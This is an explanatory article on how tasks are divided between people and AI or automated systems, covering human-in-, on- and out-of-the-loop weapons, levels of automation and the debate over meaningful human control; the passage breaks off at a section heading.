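# Dividing tasks between people and AI systems, and whether the weapons race takes people out of the loop

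## What does it mean for a person to be in, on or out of the loop?

Function allocation is the decision about which tasks in a system a person does, which a machine does, and who may overrule whom. Artificial intelligence has widened the range of tasks machines can do, from sorting job applications to picking out targets in war. "The loop" is the repeated cycle in which a system takes in information, reaches a decision and acts on it. A person in the loop takes part in that cycle, a person on the loop watches over it, and a person out of the loop has no part in it.

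The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of advisers to the European Commission, wrote in the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) that the division of tasks between people and AI systems "should follow human-centric design principles and leave meaningful opportunity for human choice". The sentence appears under respect for human autonomy, one of the group's four ethical principles, and the lines after it concern the oversight of work processes and AI's effect on working life. The group was therefore not thinking chiefly of weapons, and applying the sentence to them stretches its meaning, though the group's own remarks on weapons give some reason to try.

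The group derived seven requirements from its principles. One is human agency and oversight, under which ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines*, an Austrian government summary, lists three approaches. As the group defined them, a human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. A human on the loop can intervene during the system's design and monitors its operation. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider effects on society, and decides whether, when and how to use it.

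The group said that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". People don't want to approve every message that a spam filter blocks, for example. The group proposed that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing it needs and the stricter its governance must be, with no fixed minimum of oversight. This rule works well when a system's makers can test it under the conditions in which it will be used. It is harder to follow in war, where an opponent tries to create conditions that nobody tested.

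The Guidelines also contain a short passage on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which the group considered among the most troubling uses of AI. The group said these weapons range from missiles capable of selective targeting to learning machines that decide whom, when and where to fight. It warned that they could lead to an uncontrollable arms race on an unprecedented scale, and to military settings in which people give up almost all control and nobody deals with the risk of malfunction. It sided with the European Parliament, which had called in September 2018 for a common, legally binding position. The group presented an arms race and a loss of human control as two possible results of developing these weapons, but it did not claim that the race causes the loss of control or explain how it might.

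The Guidelines are voluntary, and the EU AI Act, the binding law that followed in 2024, does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

### The steps of an attack

An attack can be broken into five steps: finding an object, identifying it, deciding to attack it, striking it and assessing the result. Machines can take part in all five. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lists the functions that designers may automate while an operator still chooses the targets. These are acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, pointing them out to the operator, ranking them, timing the shot, and terminal guidance, the onboard steering that takes a munition through the last stretch to its target.

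What separates the three positions is who acts at the step "decide":

- With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves that attack.
- With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With a human out of the loop, the system, once activated, selects and attacks targets, and no person approves the attack or is in a position to stop it.

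A weapon can therefore have a human in the loop even when software does nearly everything else. Armed forces also use decision-support systems, which find, rank or recommend targets but leave the decision to attack to a person. This software may sift through thousands of objects before recommending one to an officer. The officer is still in the loop, because the term refers only to who decides, however much the software has shaped the decision.

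A person in command decides whether, when and within what limits to use a system, without necessarily approving each action, and can be in, on or out of the loop. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition, an armed drone that waits over an area and destroys itself in striking a target, to search a valley for an hour without a radio link. The commander is in command, having chosen the place, the time and the kind of target, but is out of the loop when the drone finds a vehicle and dives at it.

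The expert group's terms differ from this military usage, most of all for "on the loop". In military usage, a person on the loop watches an attack as it unfolds and can call it off. The group's definition requires only that people can intervene during design and monitor the system's operation. It puts the power to override a system's decision under "human in command". A weapon could therefore meet the group's description of "on the loop" if engineers shaped its behaviour carefully and operators followed it on a screen but had no way to stop it. In military terms, the human would be out of the loop. A government that promises "human oversight" of its weapons in the group's sense is therefore promising less than a listener might assume.

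Writers on weapons also disagree with each other about terms. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons with a human on the loop, but the American directive limits the word to weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected.

| Position of the person | Term of the US Department of Defense | Term in *Warfare* |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | In the loop |
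| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| Out of the loop | Autonomous | Fully autonomous |

The rows correspond only roughly. Under the American definition, an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and need not approve the attack on each tank. The entry gives a self-aiming rifle as an example of "on the loop". A person picks the target, and the rifle chooses when to fire. The timing of a shot is part of the "strike" step, so by the definitions above the shooter is in the loop.

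### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". Engaging a target means attacking it. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) calls this the standard view because the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many scholars, including critics of the weapons, hold some version of it.

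The definition of an autonomous weapon system depends on what the weapon can do, while being in, on or out of the loop describes a person's role in a particular use of it. A gun with a manual and an automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon system even when its crew approves every shot. The definition also does not require any minimum level of intelligence. Lundgren and Wood point out that a purely mechanical device can meet it, as can several classes of weapon that armies have owned for decades.

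Landmines are the oldest of these. The soldier who lays a mine does not know who will step on it, or when, and nobody approves the explosion. Modern sensors discriminate more finely than a pressure plate, but they too react to physical quantities, such as heat or the shape of a radar echo. That a plate merely reacts to weight is therefore a weak reason to deny that it "selects" a target. Lundgren and Wood accordingly count landmines under the standard definition. The US Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive, along with unguided munitions and those that an operator steers by hand. That exclusion settles which office handles mines but not whether they meet the definition.

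Guided missiles are harder to classify because their category can depend on how a crew uses them. Some "fire and forget" missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The seeker switches on in flight and homes in on what it finds in its field of view, which the directive calls the acquisition basket. The department classes these missiles as semi-autonomous only if the crew follows procedures that make it as likely as possible that the basket contains only targets an operator has selected. A crew meets this condition by firing at a known column of tanks on an empty road, but not by sending the same missile to search a wide area for any tank of a certain model, because the department states that a type of target is not a specific target group. Anti-radiation missiles, which home in on the emissions of enemy radars, raise the same difficulty, and Lundgren and Wood name them among the old weapons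 that the standard definition covers.

Defensive guns and interceptors are hard to classify as "on" or "out of" the loop. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, fires at missiles in their last seconds of flight towards a ship, and Israel's Iron Dome shoots down rockets. Both may allow for human control, but a person's ability to monitor and react is slight compared with the machine's, so *Warfare* places them, together with automatic sentry guns, among the out-of-the-loop systems. Once a commander switches on a sentry gun, it fires at anything that moves within a set area, though the commander can also switch it off. If an off switch were enough to put a person on the loop, hardly any weapon with a working radio link would be out of the loop. *Warfare* concludes that the sentry gun is out of the loop because it both selects and engages targets, and that "on" and "out of" the loop differ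 only in degree.

The American directive offers a better test than the switch. It defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that gives operators the ability to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which means they need enough time to do so. If a person needs several seconds to notice an error and act, and the gun completes its burst in less, the person is on the loop in name only. The same gun may pass this test against a single slow drone and fail it against a salvo of missiles.

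Even the word "select" refers to different steps of an attack in different sources. In *Warfare*'s account of Iron Dome, the radar selects an object by detecting and identifying it, and engagement begins with judging whether the object is a viable target. The US Department of Defense defines selection as identifying a target "for engagement", which already includes that judgement. Under *Warfare*'s looser definition, a machine selects whenever it recognises something, so weapons that wait for a person's approval would be halfway to autonomy.

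States have an interest in where the boundary falls. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence defined autonomous systems as those "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and declared that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood judge that the ministry chose such a strict definition for political effect, because almost nothing could meet it. The ministry has since replaced the document with a less strict one. In 2026 a group of governmental experts agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. According to Lundgren and Wood, this definition largely follows the American wording and adds that the weapon must be capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life. They object that this is too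 broad, because even an interceptor built to hit only rockets can kill people if debris falls on a town.

They propose giving up the search for one perfect definition. They would keep a broad base definition and add terms as the purpose requires, such as whether a weapon attacks people or only objects. This is sensible advice for the question of human control. If mines and Phalanx count as autonomous weapons, the claim that such weapons are "already in use" is true but almost uninformative. It becomes informative once the speaker adds what the weapon may attack, where, for how long, and whether anyone could stop it in time.

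### A system that needs nobody, and a person who has lost track

So far "out of the loop" has described a system that attacks without anyone's approval and that no one can stop. Psychologists who study automation use the phrase for an operator who has full authority to intervene but no longer knows what the system is doing or why. In what they call the out-of-the-loop performance problem, people who only monitor an automated system lose awareness and skill, and the loss shows when they must take over. Researchers have measured this in experiments on operators.

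Either condition can exist without the other. An operator who must approve every strike is in the loop by the weapon's design, but has lost track if they confirm the fortieth recommendation of the night without examining it. The commander of the loitering munition over the valley may understand its sensors, the terrain and the likely traffic very well, and still have no way to stop the dive.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns against treating a person's presence as proof of control (EDPS, 2025). It argues that adding a human to an automated decision does not in itself ensure better outcomes, and that organisations should not use that person to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. It traces many failures to poor implementation or a lack of control over the system. The EDPS is writing about automated decisions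 about individuals and provides no evidence about combat, but a weapon operator's approval can fail to provide real control for the same reasons.

The two conditions also need different remedies. A legal duty to have a person approve each attack would rule out a weapon that operates without a person. But an operator who has lost track of what is happening needs time, information and practice, which that duty would not provide.

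## How do designers decide which tasks go to people and which to machines?

Whether an operator gets that time, information and practice depends largely on how designers divided the work before anyone switched the system on. Their oldest written method dates from 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report for the US National Research Council on the future of air traffic control. Fitts and his nine co-authors wanted a general answer to the problem of dividing responsibility between people and machines, and they drew up eleven statements about which of the two does what better. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint all eleven, which run in substance:

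| People do better at | Machines of 1951 do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
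| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Taken literally, the list means that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave to people whatever people do better. Engineers later nicknamed it MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

The left-hand column is out of date. Computers now recall far more than any person can, recognise faces and other patterns, and reason inductively, since machine learning consists of drawing general rules from examples. Fitts's group expected something like this and wrote that nobody could foresee what engineers would build. The rule itself is a deeper problem. If performance alone decides who does a task, tasks will keep moving from people to machines as machines improve, without limit. Under this rule, a program that recognises vehicles in drone video better than a tired analyst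 should take over that task, and if a program could weigh the risk to bystanders better than an officer, it should take over that decision too. The European expert group's demand for "meaningful opportunity for human choice" therefore needs a justification other than who performs better.

Fitts came to see the difficulty himself. In 1962 he wrote that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, engineers could presumably build a device to perform it too, so if only people can do a task, that is because psychologists don't yet understand how they do it. He also called his list "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou still defend it as a theory that explains which tasks engineers automate, though not as a guide for engineers. They point out that in aviation, robotics and driving, machines mostly collect data and handle routine control while people diagnose,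 plan and decide. That was a fair description in 2011, but software has since taken on a good deal of diagnosis and planning. A description of what engineers usually automate also gives no reason to think that they divided the work well.

The rest of the 1951 report is better than the list. It urges "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they break down. According to the report, controllers cannot make intelligent decisions in an emergency unless they have understood the traffic for a short time beforehand, and pilots who rely too much on the autopilot may lose skill in flying by hand. The report concludes that people should have active tasks. These points do not fit into a two-column comparison because they concern what happens to people after machines take over some of the work.

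### Leftover allocation

Engineers can also skip the comparison, automate everything that is technically possible and affordable, and leave people whatever remains. This is called leftover allocation. Unlike Fitts's rule, it gives machines the tasks that they can do passably but people do better.

Nobody designs the person's job under this approach. It usually consists of handling the cases that engineers could not program, such as rare failures and ambiguous signals, and watching the machine do everything else. That is close to the job Fitts's group warned about. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) recounts that, after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised automation that companies introduce "because we can", without enough thought for the human element.

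Designers still use the approach despite such criticism because the savings from automating a task are easy to count, while the damage to the remaining human job may not show until something goes wrong. A weapon can have a leftover operator too. For example, a gun's radar, computer and mount might do all the work, and its makers might keep a "fire" button only because a regulation requires a person to press it. The gunner would be in the loop even though nobody had asked whether the gunner could do anything useful there.

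### Ten levels and four stages

Both approaches treat a task as belonging either to a person or to a machine, although the 1951 report had already sketched roles in between, such as automatic control under a human monitor. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, drew up a finer scale of ten levels:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and acts alone.
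2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if the software determines that it should.
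10. It decides and acts alone, and disregards the person.

Levels 1 to 5 all leave a human in the loop, so the scale distinguishes between jobs that the military term covers as one. For example, one officer may have to choose among every object in an area, while another approves or rejects a single recommendation. Level 6 corresponds roughly to a human on the loop. At level 7 and above, nobody can prevent the action, though a person who learns of it may still stop the next one.

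A single number is awkward for a system that does some things by itself and others hardly at all. Sheridan later worked on this problem with two psychologists. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a task into four stages and gave each stage its own level of automation. In air traffic control the stages might look like this:

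- Acquiring information: radar detects aircraft and follows them.
- Analysing it: software projects their paths and predicts that two of them will pass too close.
- Choosing an action: software proposes that one of them climb.
- Carrying it out: software sends the instruction to the cockpit.

A control centre could automate detection and prediction almost completely while a controller still chose the manoeuvre and gave the instruction by voice. The steps of an attack fit the same scheme. Finding an object is acquiring information, identifying it is analysis, deciding to attack it is choice, and striking it is carrying out the decision. Assessing the result begins a new round of acquiring information.

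The model includes a two-round procedure for setting the levels. The designer first proposes a level for each stage and examines how it would affect the operators. Parasuraman (2000), in *Designing automation for human use*, lists four things to consider: mental workload, or how much effort the job takes; situation awareness, or whether operators know what is going on; complacency, or whether they stop checking the machine; and skill degradation, or whether they forget how to do the task themselves. The designer revises any proposal that does badly. Once a proposal passes, the designer considers in the second round how reliable the automation is, what consequences its decisions and actions could have, and how easily it fits in with other systems.

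The order of the rounds matters. A very reliable machine may still do badly in the first round, since people have the least reason to check a machine that is nearly always right. Designers following Fitts's rule would have approved it at once. But Parasuraman and his co-authors went too far in claiming that the model offers "an objective basis" for these decisions. Automation that lightens an operator's workload may also leave the operator less aware of what is happening, and someone then has to judge how much awareness to give up for a lighter workload.

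### The dispute over levels

All these methods start from a set of functions and assign each one, wholly or to some degree, to a person or a machine. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject that starting point. They argue that automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so giving one function to a machine also changes the rest of the human job. For example, software that advises air traffic controllers on keeping two aircraft apart gives them the new task of reading and judging its advice. De Winter and Dodou cite an expert panel that warned in 1998 that controllers who rely on such advice might lose their own skill at resolving conflicts. If that happened, a designer who had kept controllers as a backup because of that skill could no longer count on it. Dekker and Woods would have designers ask how to make people and machines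 work together, instead of which should do what.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a paper on Dekker's website, extends the complaint to the whole field of human factors, which Fitts helped to found. It argues that comparing people with machines led the field to treat training, design and automation as ways to make people perform as reliably as the machines they work with.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues raise a different objection in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. They argue that function allocation and most of its rivals use the machine's level of autonomy as the benchmark for deciding who does what. Their own approach, coactive design, centres on interdependence. For example, suppose that software discards faint radar tracks before they reach the controller's screen. At the stage of choosing an action, the controller decides alone, at level 1, and appears to be in full control,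 but cannot decide anything about an aircraft that the software has removed from view. Scoring each stage separately would not reveal this, so a designer would have to trace what the controller's choice depends on.

For weapons, the most relevant criticism may be the one about responsibility. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that David Kaber, an engineer who defends levels of automation, lists among the common objections that they do not identify who is responsible for what a system does. Metcalfe and van Diggelen (2021), who work for the US Army's research laboratory and the Dutch research organisation TNO, make a related point in *Design Considerations for Future Human-AI Ecosystems*. They argue that function allocation divides authority sharply according to who is better able to act, whereas people must answer for the consequences,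 including those nobody foresaw. They distinguish delegating a skill, such as steering, from delegating under agreed rules and from delegating a whole goal and letting the machine choose the means.

In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also criticized levels of autonomy, calling them "unproductive" as the scientific basis for planning development. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues used the board's report as an occasion to attack common misconceptions about autonomy in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*.

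#### Do levels predict anything?

A designer choosing between level 5 and level 6 automation wants to know how the choice will affect the crew. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that existing research can show this. They reexamined a 2014 meta-analysis in which Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that the degree of automation predicts how people perform. Only four of the experiments had participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning compared those four with one of their own, in which licensed nuclear power plant operators worked in a full simulator.

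Routine performance was unrelated to the degree of automation in three of the five experiments, including the one with nuclear operators. It improved with more automation in one experiment and got worse in the other. The nuclear operators' awareness of their situation rose with more automation, although designers usually fear that it will fall. Five experiments are too few to show that the level of automation makes no difference to skilled crews, but they do show that it is risky to infer the behaviour of such crews from that of students with a few hours' training.

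Some practitioners have given up on levels of automation after trying them. Several airlines at first had policies that ranked cockpit automation in a fixed hierarchy, but they dropped the ranking because pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately and in many combinations. At a workshop of petroleum engineers in 2014, nobody said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful for designing automated drilling.

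#### The defenders' reply

Defenders of function allocation have several answers. De Winter and Dodou think it unfair to accuse Fitts of describing people as if they were machines, since his list credits people with improvisation and judgement, which nobody at the time could describe in mechanical terms. They add that theories of teamwork between people and machines are hard to test and do not tell an engineer whether to automate a given function. They report that Gavan Lintern, another researcher in the field, thinks nobody who takes the idea of abandoning function allocation seriously can hope to work with engineers. Sheridan objected that "cooperation" between people and machines still needs a useful definition.

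The 2000 model also avoids part of Dekker and Woods's criticism. Two years before Dekker and Woods published it, Parasuraman and his co-authors had written that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and they included their first round of criteria for that reason. The criticism applies much more strongly to Fitts's rule and leftover allocation.

Kaber concedes that experiments on levels of automation have produced inconsistent results. He still considers the levels handy and the best tool researchers can offer designers, and he wants researchers to develop more detailed models before abandoning the levels. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the lack of a better theory does not make this one reliable, and that after more than 65 years they see little hope in refining it.

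The critics have the stronger argument about prediction. But somebody still has to decide who does what, especially for a weapon, because commanders and lawyers need to know whether the software may fire without approval. Levels and stages are useful for recording that decision. A buyer can learn what the software will do from a specification such as "level 5 at the stage of choice", but can learn very little from it about how well the crew will decide.

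### High automation and high human control

The ten levels also carry an assumption that Shneiderman, a computer scientist, wants to remove. On a single line from human control to computer control, each step towards automation costs the person some control. He replaces the line with two dimensions, automation and human control, either of which can be high or low:

| | Low automation | High automation |
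|---|---|---|
| High human control | Bicycle, piano | Surgical robot |
| Low human control | Clock, mousetrap, landmine | Airbag, pacemaker, defensive weapon |

Shneiderman thinks that designers should combine high automation with high human control in complex and poorly understood tasks. A surgical robot, for example, gives a surgeon more control by allowing more precise cuts in organs that are difficult to reach. Shneiderman also warns against too much automation and too much human control. The makers of the Boeing 737 MAX believed that one of its automatic flight systems could not fail, left it out of the manual, and did not train pilots to switch it off. Too much human control can also kill, so jet engines have an interlock that stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until the landing gear detects the ground.

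The surgical robot is a convincing example, but it is weaker evidence against the four-stage model than Shneiderman suggests. The surgeon chooses where to cut, and the robot makes the cut. Parasuraman and his co-authors would describe this as low automation at the stage of choice and high automation at the stage of action, which their model allows. Control and automation coexist easily when they apply to different stages, but they conflict when a person and a machine could each make the same decision and there is time for only one of them to make it.

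Shneiderman groups defensive weapons with airbags, as systems that must act too fast for anyone to intervene, and says that such systems need extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. He also lists the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War, among the disasters of excessive autonomy. These views are consistent if the Patriot failed because it lacked the care he calls for. But the comparison with airbags makes high automation without human control look safer in war than it is, because airbag makers can study thousands of ordinary crashes, while the makers of air-defence systems have few battles to learn from, fought against opponents who change their methods.

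### Starting from the person's role

In *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) propose a three-step, human-centric procedure that reverses the order of work. A team of work psychologists, AI engineers and people who do the job would carry out the steps.

The team first studies how people perform the task, through observation and interviews, and records what knowledge each subtask takes and how people acquire it. In the second step, the team lists possible AI functions for each subtask, separating those that would support a person from those that would replace one. It then describes what the person would do with each function in place and rates the resulting role. Zinsli and colleagues supply two low-to-high scales for this. One rates how regularly people would still use the knowledge the task requires, and the other rates whether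 they would still gain experience, reflect on it and try out what they had learned. If a role scores badly, the team changes the AI functions and rates the role again. The team moves to the third step, designing the screens and controls, only when the role is acceptable. Zinsli and colleagues insist on this order because a good interface cannot fix a role that nobody could perform.

An invented company illustrates the method. It plans heating and ventilation systems and wants AI to help it prepare quotations. The team rejects the obvious plan, which is to have software analyse the project data and generate the technical requirements for a planner to check. Planners who no longer worked through the data would lose the understanding they need to check the requirements, and would be worse at the planning that follows. In the final design, planners analyse the data without AI. At the planning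 stage, the planner proposes systems and states what each should achieve, and the software lists the evidence for and against.

Designers using leftover allocation would have automated the analysis, and so would those using Fitts's rule if the software did it better than people. Designers using the 2000 model might have caught the problem, because skill degradation is one of its criteria, but they could still have accepted some loss of skill in exchange for a lighter workload. Zinsli and colleagues require an acceptable role for people before the design can proceed. Their method can therefore lead to less automation than the technology allows, which a manufacturer under pressure to cut costs or reaction times may find hard to accept.

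There is no evidence yet that the method works. The heating company is fictitious, and the team is still evaluating the procedure in a European project on electricity grids, railways and air traffic. None of those settings includes an enemy who gains from every second a planner spends forming hypotheses. Zinsli and colleagues also make a broader claim, that people are not capable of supervising an AI system that processes more data than people can and uses a model that people do not understand. They base this claim on earlier research and do not test it. If true, it would count against any weapon whose safety depends on a supervisor noticing the machine's errors.

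Human-centred design also has a weaker version, which is more about who has authority than who does the work. Researchers disagree about whether AI should become a teammate or remain a tool. Shneiderman rejects calling AI a teammate. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, accepts AI as a possible collaborator, provided that people keep the leading role and ultimate authority. But designers can easily specify that people have authority without giving them a workable role. The planner who checks requirements without having seen the data has ultimate authority over them, and Zinsli and colleagues reject that arrangement because the authority would soon exist only in name.

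### Three systems with a human in the loop

The difference between authority and work is clear in weapons. A human is in the loop when an air-defence battery waits for its crew to approve each launch, when the operator of a loitering munition picks the target over a video link, and when a program recommends targets to an officer at a headquarters. The table uses the ten levels for the stage of choice, which they fit best, and rougher grades for the other stages. The scores are illustrative, since models of each kind differ.

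| Stage | Air-defence battery | Loitering munition | Target-recommending program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: radar searches the sky and follows objects | Low: the operator steers the camera | High: software gathers images, signals and records |
| Analysing it | High: software classifies objects and ranks the threats | Low: the operator identifies what the camera shows | High: software links the data and ranks possible targets |
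| Choosing an action | Level 5: the system proposes a launch and fires on approval | Level 1: the operator chooses the target | Level 4: the program suggests a target and the officer decides |
| Carrying it out | High: the interceptor steers itself | High: terminal guidance steers the last stretch | Low: people plan and carry out the strike |

The battery's crew may have only seconds to decide, and they see a symbol that the software has already labelled hostile. They can refuse to fire, but they have few ways to check the label. Their job alternates between long stretches of watching and a few moments of very high workload.

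The munition's operator performs most of the tasks that software performs in the battery. The operator searches for and identifies targets on every mission, and so would score well for both knowledge and learning on the scales of Zinsli and colleagues. The operator has delegated steering the last stretch, which is a skill in Metcalfe and van Diggelen's sense. If terminal guidance continues after the radio link fails, the operator cannot call off the dive when a bus drives into view.

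The officer at headquarters often has more time than either of them, and can ask for further evidence or consult a colleague. Interdependence also matters most here, because the officer sees only what the program passes on. If the program produces recommendations faster than officers can examine them, they lose the extra time too.

These differences also determine how much has to change before the person loses the power to approve. On a battery with an automatic mode, the crew can move the stage of choice from level 5 to level 6 by turning a switch, and nothing else changes. The munition cannot search a valley by itself until its makers have automated finding, identifying and choosing targets, and by then its operator is delegating something close to a whole goal. The recommending program has no weapon, so it could not attack on its own unless somebody connected it to one.

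These people also need different kinds of help. The battery's crew need frequent rehearsal and rules agreed in advance about which aircraft may fly where, because they have no time to practice or agree on rules during an attack. The munition's operator needs to be able to abort until the last possible moment. The officer needs access to the raw evidence, a limit on the number of recommendations per shift, and a way to find out what the program discarded.

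## When does a person who approves or supervises an attack have a real choice?

Raw evidence and a limit on recommendations would help the officer at headquarters, but they do not establish how much control is enough. Participants in the debate on weapons usually call the standard "meaningful human control", which means that people must have real, not merely formal, control over attacks.

### From a campaign paper to the treaty talks

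The phrase comes from Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy by a group that campaigns to prevent harm from weapons. The British government had told Parliament that the operation of weapon systems would "always be under human control". A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note was less strict. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

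Both statements could be true, because somebody always sets some parameters for a mission, even a fully autonomous one. Article 36 replied that setting parameters is "clearly not sufficient human control". The group wanted human control over each individual attack. The people responsible should know what is in the target area, why an object has been suggested as a target, what the mission is for and what the weapon will do in that area. An operator should have to take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack should be accountable for the result.

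The idea of meaningful human control spread quickly. Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, told the Human Rights Council that people should "in one way or another retain meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Filling the Empty Box* credits Article 36 with putting the concept at the centre of the debate. By 2014 it was a central theme of the CCW talks, though it still has no universally accepted definition, according to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025). The UN expert group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", as Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues note in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026).

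The most common complaint about "meaningful human control" is that it is vague. In a background paper for the treaty talks, Article 36 (2016) answered that any other adjective, such as "appropriate" or "sufficient", would leave the same question open, and that states should move on to defining the elements of control. The paper's two premises are that most people consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates they should, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not substantively control the attack.

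The law of war already requires combatants to gather information about a target, so the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* argues that this element of the standard adds nothing. But that duty does not settle how much a commander must know about a place before sending a weapon there, and a commander could formally meet it while knowing very little.

### Tracking and tracing

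The best-known attempt to say what makes control meaningful, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), adapts an older philosophical theory of responsibility. On John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see good reason to run into the street and help a stranger, yet be unable to go. We don't blame that person, because the process fails to respond to reasons. The paper treats a weapon as part of the process by which people decide and act, and adapts both conditions to it.

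They call the first condition tracking. A system meets it if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. For example, such a system would detect children at the target if they were present, detect their absence if they were not, and change its behaviour accordingly.

A landmine fails this test. The soldier who lays it has a reason to stop enemy troops, but the explosion depends only on weight. The mine will still explode under a farmer, or after the war has ended, when the soldier's reason no longer applies. Software that learns from examples can fail less visibly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It seemed to work well until somebody noticed that it was detecting the snow behind most of the wolves. A munition trained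 mainly on pictures of tanks in snow could likewise pass every winter trial by detecting snow.

The second condition, tracing, is that what the system does can be traced back to at least one designer or user who properly understands its capabilities and possible effects and bears moral responsibility for them. That person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when the crash happens, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink.

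The landmine can pass this second test because the soldier who lays it knows exactly how it works, but a more sophisticated weapon may fail it. Suppose an army buys a loitering munition abroad. The manufacturer's engineers know which vehicles the software confuses, but not where the army will use it. The commander knows the valley and when buses run through it, but knows the weapon only from its sales brochure. The operator knows only how to work the controls. If the munition hits a bus, no one involved will have understood both the weapon and its likely effects in that valley. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would give users a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers a duty to make that check possible.

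Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. A system may track the reasons of a designer or a legislator instead of the operator's, so a weapon with the human out of the loop could in principle satisfy both. As the two philosophers acknowledge, a system under meaningful control in this sense can also serve a bad cause. People may also disagree about whose reasons are relevant. The theory explains well why the landmine and the imported munition are troubling in different ways. It is much less useful to an inspector, because nobody can observe how a weapon would behave in every situation it might meet.

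### Four properties for designers

A team of 13 researchers that included van den Hoven tried to bring the theory closer to engineering. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, derive four properties. Their own examples are automated cars and hiring software, so the weapons below are illustrations:

- The system has an explicit domain that covers both what it can do and what it morally ought to do, and it stays inside that domain. A munition might be able to find vehicles in a town, for instance, while its makers and commanders confine it to open country.
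- People and software have compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits. An air-defence system lacks this property if its software labels an aircraft "hostile" for flying without a transponder and the crew take the label to mean that somebody has confirmed an enemy.
- People have the ability and the authority to control the system that their responsibility calls for. An operator with an abort button lacks the ability once the drone flies out of radio range.
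- Explicit links connect the system's actions to decisions by people who knew that they were responsible, for example through a log that investigators can inspect.

The third property is the most directly relevant to choice. The team's rule is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who merely signs off on the software's hiring recommendations has authority without ability, and becomes a scapegoat when something goes wrong. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* observes that the operator enters the process late and can influence it only if the design allows.

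Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues identified the properties they propose by brainstorming across disciplines, and have not shown that systems with these properties turn out better. They also concede that the moral boundaries of a domain will remain blurred. For a weapon, those boundaries are blurred in the cases where this does the most harm, such as when an armed man may be a soldier or a farmer guarding his sheep.

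### Conditions that can be checked

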